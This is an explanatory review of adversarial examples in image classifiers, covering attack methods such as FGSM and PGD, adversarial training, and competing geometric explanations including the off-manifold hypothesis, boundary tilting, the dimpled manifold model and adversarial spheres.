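# Adversarial examples, the data manifold and non-semantic features

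## What adversarial examples are and what the off-manifold claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The alteration to the picture is usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, but they still disagree about what causes it.

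One explanation assumes that real photographs occupy a very thin region of the space of all possible images. Training uses only points in that region. On this view, an adversarial change pushes a picture just outside the region, where the patterns the model uses no longer correlate with the label. This explanation combines several claims that need different evidence.

### A panda and a gibbon

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. For ImageNet, a much larger collection, networks commonly take 150,528. The classifier computes a probability for each label from this list and predicts the most probable label. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network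 gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Training pictures and ordinary test pictures are drawn from the same probability distribution, called the data distribution, D. A high test score is therefore evidence of how well the classifier does on pictures drawn from D, but little evidence of how well it does on others.

The best-known demonstration, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), used a photograph of a panda and a network called GoogLeNet. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and an altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

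### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal definition. For an image x with correct class c\*, an attacker looks for a change δ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The first condition means the network misclassifies the altered image. The second keeps the change within the perturbation budget, ε. The subscript p specifies how to measure the size of the change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8. A *regular* adversarial example is one whose perturbation is restricted only by this budget.

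The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "still looks like the same thing". *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading robust network got wrong under attack, gave them to a few people and the language model GPT-4, and on that basis classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. More than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were therefore arguably not mistakes.

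To find δ, an attacker who can see inside the network uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss, a single step known as the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

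Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of allowed changes, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard attack. For several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points within the budget and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better, but they grant that their experiments don't rule out isolated points with higher loss.

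The same authors wrote the defence, adversarial training, as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. A network trained this way is called a *robust model*, and one trained on unaltered data is called a *standard model*. On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly after standard training. After adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% correctly on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8.

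That last number is an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no change within the budget causes a mistake. Researchers can't search every allowed change, so they report the share that survives the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks also used to score models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 98 robust models from the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%, and the best reached 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The 98 models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of a standard model with the same or a similar architecture.

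Finally, an adversarial example made for one model often works against another whose parameters the attacker never used. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this effect, called *transfer*. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network directly with 7-step PGD, its accuracy was 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on an independently trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, its accuracy was 64.2%, still far below the 87.3% for clean images.

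### Pockets and straight lines

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first applied the name "adversarial examples" to deep networks, and offered the first explanation of them, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried they found one that was hard to see. In one example, such changes made the network AlexNet label a row of assorted photographs "ostrich". They suggested that adversarial inputs sit in low-probability "pockets", so rare that a test set never contains one, yet scattered so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that every image has one close by. Their own transfer results fit this badly. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial images made for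 a network from one half, with the change enlarged somewhat, caused a 43% error rate in a network from the other half, while random noise of the same size caused under 3%. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, they would have no reason to occur in the same places in another network. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) added that nobody had proposed a mechanism by which training would produce a rule that is right on irrational numbers and wrong on rational ones, though such a rule is easy to write down.

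Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the reverse, that networks are too simple in their response to small changes. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Each input changes by only ε, but the total grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual budget, the output moves by about 96 times the average weight size. They proposed that deep networks behave enough like linear models for the same sum to apply, and that attacks transfer because different networks learn similar weights from similar data. They found that errors persisted over a long unbroken stretch along the attack direction, which one would not expect if adversarial examples lay in fine pockets. Also, when a deep network and a plain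 linear one both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The literal version of the hypothesis has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where networks switch from one linear piece to another, and found more switching along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The argument that many small changes add up still holds, because it does not require the network to be linear throughout.

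### The data manifold

The linearity paper also contains an early form of the off-manifold idea. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that correct classifications occur "only on a thin manifold where x occurs in the data", and compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a set of façades that looks real only from certain viewpoints.

A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper crumpled in a three-dimensional room. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) states the manifold hypothesis as the claim that real-world high-dimensional data tend to lie on a manifold of relatively low dimension. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values, and setting them at random produces static and almost never a recognisable object. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images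 of a single CIFAR-10 class have roughly 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method. Their nearest-neighbour method, which gave the 20, underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, so it is safer to treat that figure as a lower bound. Even several times 20 would be far below 3,072.

An on-manifold change turns one plausible image into another. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) illustrate this with handwritten characters in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. A character with a bolder stroke, or an 8 without its tail, is still something a person might have written. An off-manifold change produces an image that the data distribution would never generate. In their character set, certain background pixels always have the same value, so an image in which one of those pixels is slightly grey has zero probability, even if it looks ordinary.

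Mistakes can happen on the manifold too. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example of an image with label y as an altered version x̃ for which the classifier's answer f(x̃) is wrong although y remains the most probable label under the data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y .$$

The condition rules out changing a 5 into a 6 and then counting the classifier's answer of 6 as an error. Off the manifold, the data distribution can't be used to check the right label, because it never produces images like the altered panda. The network's answer is an error only because people judge that the image still shows a panda.

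### Three claims under one name

The off-manifold explanation, as people commonly put it, contains three claims:

1. Regular adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.
2. Models fail there because training never constrained what they do in those directions, or because they use patterns that predict the label on the data but are brittle.
3. Reliance on the same patterns makes models fail under natural distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data and no attacker is involved.

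The claim about location is the one most often stated explicitly. Stutz and colleagues called it widely accepted in 2018 and supported it by measuring distances from the manifold, though they noted that others had also found adversarial examples on the manifold. More recently, *GeoDetect* (2026) makes the claim for vision-language models, which match pictures with text. In its version, normal inputs lie within some distance α of a manifold, and attacked inputs lie at least γ away, with γ larger than α. This manifold is made up of embeddings, the model's internal codes for its inputs, rather than images, so a result about one manifold does not necessarily hold for the other.

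Even if it is true, the claim about location doesn't explain much. If the manifold has 20 dimensions out of 3,072, a change in a random direction has, on average, under 1% of its squared length along the manifold. Almost any small change therefore moves an input off the manifold, including random noise that networks mostly tolerate. The location claim doesn't explain why particular off-manifold directions do so much damage, which is the subject of the second claim.

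### Useful features, robust and not

The idea of a predictive but brittle pattern has a precise form in Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A *feature* is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It might measure how furry the picture is, or something no person has a word for. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label on the data distribution:

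$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates after an attacker has done the worst possible to every image within the allowed set of changes, Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful *non-robust feature* passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Strictly, this means an attacker can push its average correlation below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class. Looser usage also includes features whose correlation an attacker can only reduce to zero. Standard training rewards features only for predicting the label, which non-robust features do as well as robust ones.

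A made-up example shows how this fits with the manifold. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is large and visible, and it is close to +1 for one class and close to −1 for the other. The second, x₂, is faint and always equals x₁/100 in the data. The data therefore lie on a line, which is the manifold here. On that line the feature 100·x₂ equals x₁, so it is just as useful. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.02 can move x₂ from 0.01 to −0.01, which flips the feature from +1 to −1, but can only lower x₁ from 1 to 0.98. So x₁ is robust, and 100·x₂ is useful but non-robust.

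Two classifiers each predict the positive class when their score is above zero. The first has the score 1.1·x₁, and the second has the score 0.1·x₁ + 100·x₂. The scores are identical at every point on the line, so no amount of data from this distribution can distinguish the classifiers. At the attacked point (1, −0.01), just off the line, the scores are 1.1 and −0.9.

The classifier with the faint coordinate fails because training never constrained it off the line. It is also correct to say that it fails because it uses a predictive pattern that is easy to reverse. Both explanations describe the same fact. On the data, x₂ predicts the class, but an attacker can move off the data by changing x₂ without changing the class, which people read from x₁. Papers that present the two as competing explanations often make more similar claims than it seems.

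The two can also occur separately. If we add a third coordinate that is always zero in the data, training gives no signal about its weight, which may stay at its random starting value. An attacker can then exploit this coordinate even though it predicts nothing. A network with a different starting value would have a different weakness, so this fault is specific to the model. Now suppose instead that x₂ has some natural scatter, so that a few genuine members of the positive class have x₂ = −0.01. The pattern is still useful on average and still easy to reverse, but the attacked input now lies among real data, so the attack exploits a brittle pattern without leaving the manifold.

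Unconstrained directions alone give no strong reason to expect transfer, but two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer this way and support the explanation with experiments that retrain networks on adversarial images. They write that their findings do not exclude other causes, and they cite adversarial examples constructed by Nakkiran that exploit no non-robust feature. They also concede that their formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad, since a robust feature mixed with a useless brittle one can meet it, but they argue that such mixtures could not have produced their experimental results.

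### Two meanings of "non-semantic"

Writers on both adversarial examples and distribution shift say that models use "non-semantic" features, but they do not always mean the same thing by the term. A semantic feature is a property that people would accept as a reason for the label, such as the shape of an ear. A feature can fail to meet this definition in two quite different ways.

Some patterns are non-semantic because people cannot see them, such as the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues call "incomprehensible to humans". Other cues are visible but unrelated to what the label means. In an example from lecture slides at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), a model trained on mallards photographed on water and penguins photographed on snow labels a mallard on snow as a penguin. The snow is a *spurious feature*, since it is part of the background and does not determine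 which bird is in the photo.

The difference matters because a spurious feature can be robust in the formal sense. A snowfield, for example, is still there after each colour value is changed by 8 out of 255. A meaningful feature can also be non-robust, because robustness depends on which changes the attacker may make. If those changes can be large enough, even the shape of an ear is non-robust. *Beyond Defenses* (2026), which studies 3D point clouds, lists viewpoint and sampling density among the "non-robust features" that models exploit. A change of viewpoint is easy to see, and it counts as non-robust only if the attacker may rotate the object.

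Much of the appeal of the third claim, about natural shift, comes from confusing the two meanings. Teaching material encourages this a little. The UMBC slides show the mallard a few steps before a pig that becomes an "airliner" after a tiny adversarial change, and Mądry and Kolter's tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, introduces the subject with the general point that models are used on different distributions from the ones they were trained on. The mallard and pig failures both involve a pattern that predicted the label in training and stopped doing so. But a mallard on snow is an ordinary photograph, so it lies on any reasonable manifold of natural images even if the training set had none like it. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget would also leave the cue that misleads the model untouched. To show that one kind of reliance causes both failures, someone would have to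 find that the model relies on the same features in each.

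## Theory: why directions without data leave a classifier exposed

Training leaves a random weight on any coordinate that is always zero in the data, like the third coordinate in the made-up example above. One such weight does little harm, but a CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 coordinates, and if the data leave most directions empty, there are many such weights and their effects add up. Several theoretical papers develop this idea, mostly for models far simpler than a modern image classifier.

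### A classifier with 3,000 unused inputs

Suppose the data consist of two points, at +1 and −1 on one axis, with labels to match. There are 3,000 further axes, and both points sit at zero on all of them. A linear classifier gives each coordinate x_j a weight w_j and predicts the sign of the weighted total. If the loss L depends on the label times this score, gradient descent with step size η changes each weight by

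$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, L'(y\, w\cdot x)\; y\, x_j .$$

On an unused axis, x_j is zero, so training never changes its weight. Suppose the useful weight ends at 1, while each of the other 3,000 stays at its starting value of +0.1 or −0.1, with the sign chosen at random.

The point at +1 has a score of 1. An attacker shifts every unused coordinate by a small amount t, against the sign of its weight. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1t, and together they lower it by 300t, so the label flips once t passes 1/300, or about 0.0033. The straight-line length of the whole shift is then √3000/300, or about 0.18. The classes are 2 apart, and an attacker who used only the meaningful axis would have to move the point by 1.

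A random shift of length 0.18 typically changes the score by only about 0.02, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Almost every small shift moves the input off the data line, but only shifts that line up with the leftover weights change the score much.

With m unused axes and leftover weights of size s, the flip distance along the unused axes is

$$\frac{|w_1|}{s\sqrt{m}} .$$

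Starting the weights at 0.001 instead of 0.1 raises this distance from 0.18 to 18, and the attacker's shortest route is then almost exactly along the meaningful axis. Weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, has the same effect. Training on the data counteracts the decay of the useful weight but not of the others. If those shrink by 0.1% per step, they fall a hundredfold in about 4,600 steps.

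### Boundary tilting

In the example, the decision boundary (the surface where the score is zero) separates the classes correctly but is nearly parallel to the data line. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to this tilt. They compare a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose average is closer, and call the angle δ between the two weight vectors the *deviation angle*. If the boundary passes midway between the two class averages, which lie a distance D apart, then each average is (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary. In the 3,000-axis example, δ is about 80 degrees and D is 2, so this distance is again 0.18.

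Tilting costs nothing in accuracy if the data have no variance along the direction of the tilt, and very little if they have some. For normally distributed data with variance v_z along that direction and v along the original one, tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the predicted label for a share of the data equal to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\theta\Big)\right]_{\theta_1}^{\theta_2} .$$

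With v = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, tilting the decision boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the predicted labels, so accuracy on an ordinary test set would barely change.

This account also corrects the argument that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up. Tanay and Griffin point out that in a linear model the score grows with the number of inputs as fast as the attacker's effect on it does, so the ratio between them stays constant. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, and the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter. They also built a classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier puts nearly zero weight on the left half, so changing its answer requires repainting the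 right half. Extra dimensions therefore make a classifier vulnerable only when it puts weight on them.

They attribute this tilting to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that seeks the widest gap between classes) tilted by about 87 degrees if they forced it to fit every training image, but by about 3 degrees if they allowed it some errors. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation (the penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail) increased the angle from about 4 degrees to about 83. The weights then looked noisy, like adversarial perturbations against deep networks.

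The 3,000-axis example works differently, however. The support vector machine used directions in which the data vary slightly and never tilted along completely flat ones, which gave it nothing to overfit. Overfitting also explains transfer poorly. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share many adversarial examples, which would be unlikely if each network had merely fitted chance patterns in its own half.

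### Counting the empty directions

If the data manifold has k dimensions and the input space has d, the *codimension* is d − k, the number of independent directions that leave the manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that high codimension is a key reason why adversarial examples are so common. The paper gives each class its own manifold, surrounded by a tube of all points within ε of the manifold. A classifier is robust to perturbations of size up to ε only if it is correct throughout the tube. The tube has d dimensions even if the manifold has only 20, and the training data come only from the manifold.

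Their first theorem uses two concentric spheres, one per class, with radii r₁ < r₂. Under the L2 norm, the most robust boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. Under L∞, the set of allowed changes is a cube, whose corners reach much further than its faces. In d dimensions, this brings the most robust boundary to within a distance Δ of the inner sphere, where Δ is the positive solution of

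$$4r_1\Delta + (d+3)\Delta^2 = r_2^2 - r_1^2 .$$

As d grows, Δ shrinks like 1/√d. For radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, Δ is about 0.033, while the L2-optimal boundary stays 0.15 away from both spheres. No single boundary is best for every norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this result to defend adversarial training against a charge of overfitting. Other researchers had attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist L∞ changes, and its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks. The theorem suggests that we should expect such a drop.

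They also show that training on small balls around the data points can need unrealistic amounts of data, because the balls leave much of the tube uncovered. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is robust if the sample is dense enough. This condition is hard to meet when the manifold itself has many dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that nearest neighbours fail on the outer of two concentric high-dimensional spheres. If the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, a point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from a random point on the same sphere but about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, so its nearest training point usually has the wrong label.

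Codimension measures how many independent directions without data an attacker can use. A high codimension doesn't imply that the decision boundary passes close to the data, because a classifier could ignore all of these directions, as in the half-black and half-white images. To predict fragility, a theory also has to specify which boundary training will produce.

### A theorem about trained networks

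Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the leftover-weights argument to a simple neural network. It has m hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs zero if the sum is negative (the ReLU function):

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x).$$

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The output weights uᵢ start at ±1/√m and stay fixed. Gradient descent changes only the vectors wᵢ, which start as random normal vectors with variance 1/d per coordinate. All the data lie in a linear subspace P, and ℓ is the number of dimensions perpendicular to it. Each update to wᵢ is a sum of multiples of training points. Those points all lie in P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value, as in the linear example.

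Their first result concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input. At any point x₀ of P where k neurons are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random start. A steep gradient at one point doesn't prove that the label flips nearby, since neurons can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem closes this gap, provided that ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With high probability, some change z perpendicular to the data flips the label, and its length is at most

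$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label. The direction of z depends on x₀ only through its predicted label, so one pattern, added or subtracted, works on every point in the subspace.

The 3,000-axis example looks milder with standard starting weights than it did with weights of 0.1. At variance 1/d, each leftover weight would be about 0.018, and the flip distance along the unused axes would be 1, no shorter than along the meaningful axis. But an image with d values of ordinary size has length around √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Training nearly stops once the network's outputs are moderately large, because the loss is then close to zero. The distance to the boundary therefore grows very slowly with d, at least for the training points with the smallest outputs, while the length of the image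 grows like √d.

The result describes what happens as dimensions grow, and its constants give weak guarantees at realistic sizes. With 3,072 inputs, the condition on ℓ limits the hidden layer to eight neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and opposed to the label, the bound on z is about 45 times the network's output. This is less than the image's length of 55 only when the output is close to 1 or smaller. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a technical limitation of their proof, and their small experiments show the same effect in networks that don't meet it.

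They also analyse the two remedies. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so smaller starting weights give a flatter function off the data. With weight decay of strength λ and step size η, the standard upper bound is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. Both theorems limit the gradient at points on the data, but neither rules out adversarial examples nearby.

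One experiment used three-layer networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, with the first layer's starting weights divided by larger and larger factors. As the weights shrank, attacks perpendicular to the data needed larger perturbations to change a label, and so did unrestricted attacks. The perturbation needed within the 32 dimensions hardly changed, so the networks' sensitivity along the data evidently has a cause other than the size of the starting weights.

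### When the quiet directions carry signal

Networks stayed vulnerable to adversarial examples when researchers removed the empty dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. This suggests that empty dimensions are not the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reason. It redefines the manifold by variance, so that a direction is on-manifold if the data vary a lot along it and off-manifold if they vary little. Under this definition, off-manifold directions may contain information about the label.

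In one illustration, a classifier has to distinguish birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and is usually enough to tell them apart, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less, but it distinguishes the remaining cases. A classifier that relies mostly on wing length and only slightly on the beak can label every animal correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to hummingbirds and long-winged insects.

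Suppose the hardest member of the positive class has wing coordinate −1 and beak coordinate +0.5, and the hardest negative has +1 and −0.5. A classifier with weights of 1 for wings and 2.2 for beaks labels both correctly, but each is only 0.04 from the boundary. Raising the beak weight to 20 increases that distance to 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. The weight on the quiet beak axis was too small, whereas in the 3,000-axis example the weights on the quiet axes were too large. Strong weight decay fixed that example but could make this one worse.

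Gradient descent is slow to enlarge the beak weight because it uses one step size for all directions. The loss curves most steeply where the data vary most, and a step large enough for the quiet directions would overshoot in the loud ones. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues show that the number of steps needed to learn the high-variance weights does not depend on the ratio of the two spreads. For the low-variance weights, it grows with

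$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}}{\sigma_{\text{off}}}\right)^{2},$$

where the σ's are the standard deviations of the data in the two kinds of direction. If one spread is 100 times the other, the quiet weights need about 10,000 times as many steps. The loss can meanwhile look finished, since it falls quickly to a floor set by how much the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, and then only creeps down. If the classes don't overlap there at all, the slow phase does not matter.

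Under the theory, ordinary training should produce robust networks if it runs long enough or uses a second-order method, which adjusts its steps to the curvature. Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under PGD attack kept rising long after the training loss had almost reached zero. On MNIST, accuracy reached about 80% with a second-order method and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a standard network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60% at the usual budget of 8/255.

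The CIFAR-10 figure is suspect because it would put a network trained without adversarial images above the 53.44% average of the 98 robust models that Bunzel examined. Haldar and colleagues tested only with PGD, and very long training can make PGD fail without making a network robust. As the network grows extremely confident, the gradient of the loss may become too small for computer arithmetic to represent, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. AutoAttack guards against this because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Until someone repeats the test with AutoAttack, the rising curves are weak evidence for the theory. The rise also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a very common component that rescales the signals between layers. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to training favouring different boundaries in those networks, so even if they are right, longer training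 would not make many of the networks in use robust.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an account of how a deep network's decision boundary forms. They can be read as describing a flat sheet of images in a three-dimensional room, with cats and bowls of guacamole arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. They argue that training bends a nearly flat boundary around the images because this is easier than building vertical walls between the squares. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves until it lies almost flat against the sheet. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it bends gently below the cats and above the guacamole. Every cat is then a tiny vertical step from a region that the network labels guacamole, though nothing in that region looks like guacamole.

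In this model, adversarial steps are short because the gradient perpendicular to the sheet is steep, so the boundary needs only shallow dimples to separate neighbouring images. The perturbations look like noise because they point away from all real images, including those of the target class. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends and may reduce accuracy on clean images. In the account of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training instead makes the network rely on different features.

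Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in two and three dimensions, where the boundary of a network with 4,000 hidden neurons first moved towards the data and then bent. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a widely used deep network. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts, but it was already small before training. A falling distance is also weaker evidence than a visible dimple, because many other boundary shapes would produce it.

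To test the model on real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Varying the code slightly gives the directions along the manifold. They then compared the length of each adversarial perturbation with that of its on-manifold part, and repeated the attack with steps confined to the manifold or kept off it.

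| Data set | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random direction | Same ratio, attack | Mean L2 distance, unrestricted attack | On-manifold attack | Off-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 (planes, cars) | 4.89 | 5.59 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet (goldfish, white sharks) | 6.48 | 5.5 | 0.149 | 0.849 | 0.152 |

Shamir and colleagues emphasise that on-manifold attacks had to go about four to six times as far and changed images in meaningful ways, for instance by shortening a plane's wings to make it more like a bird. But the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. If a network's score is roughly linear near an image, confining an attack to the manifold multiplies the required distance by the ratio in the third column. The measured increases, about 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 times, are close to those ratios.

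The ratios are close to what a random direction would give, and on MNIST and ImageNet the attacks were less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors. The networks were therefore not sensitive mainly to meaningful changes, or the ratios would have been near 1. But the results provide little evidence that training makes gradients more perpendicular to the manifold than one would expect from the number of dimensions.

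The approximated manifold also fits the images only loosely. The average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 from its reconstruction, about 26 times the distance an unrestricted attack needed. For ImageNet, the ratio was about 260. Directions measured at the reconstruction may therefore differ from those at the image.

The dimpled model is also in tension with the theorem for two-layer networks, even though Melamed worked on both papers. In the dimpled model, training builds the steep perpendicular gradient because it is useful, whereas in the theorem that gradient is left over from the random start and training never changes it. Both can happen in toy data. In the chessboard picture, the sheet lies at height 0.5 rather than zero, so the height coordinate works as a constant input whose weight the network can train. But even if an image had 3,000 constant coordinates, training could adjust only one combination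 of their weights.

### Errors on the manifold itself

The main counterexample to the off-manifold explanation comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, so the manifold is known exactly. The classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and found no errors on 20 million new ones.

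The next PGD attack moved the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so the point never left the manifold or changed its true class. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The errors were so rare that none appeared in a test set of millions, yet almost every point had one nearby.

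High-dimensional geometry makes this possible. On a sphere in n dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to any given equator, so even a tiny polar cap is not far from most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model classifies a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

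where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. This holds for any model, however it arranges its errors. At n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and one error in 10 million gives about 0.23. Doubling the second figure would take an error rate of roughly one in 10²⁵. They trained 60 networks of three architectures, and wherever errors were common enough to count, the measured distances came close to the limit.

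A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside that range, but the estimated error rate was around 10⁻²⁰. A typical point spreads its length evenly over the coordinates, so only the average coefficient matters, and errors in individual coefficients cancel out. An attacker looks for a point whose length is concentrated in the coordinates with bad coefficients. With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

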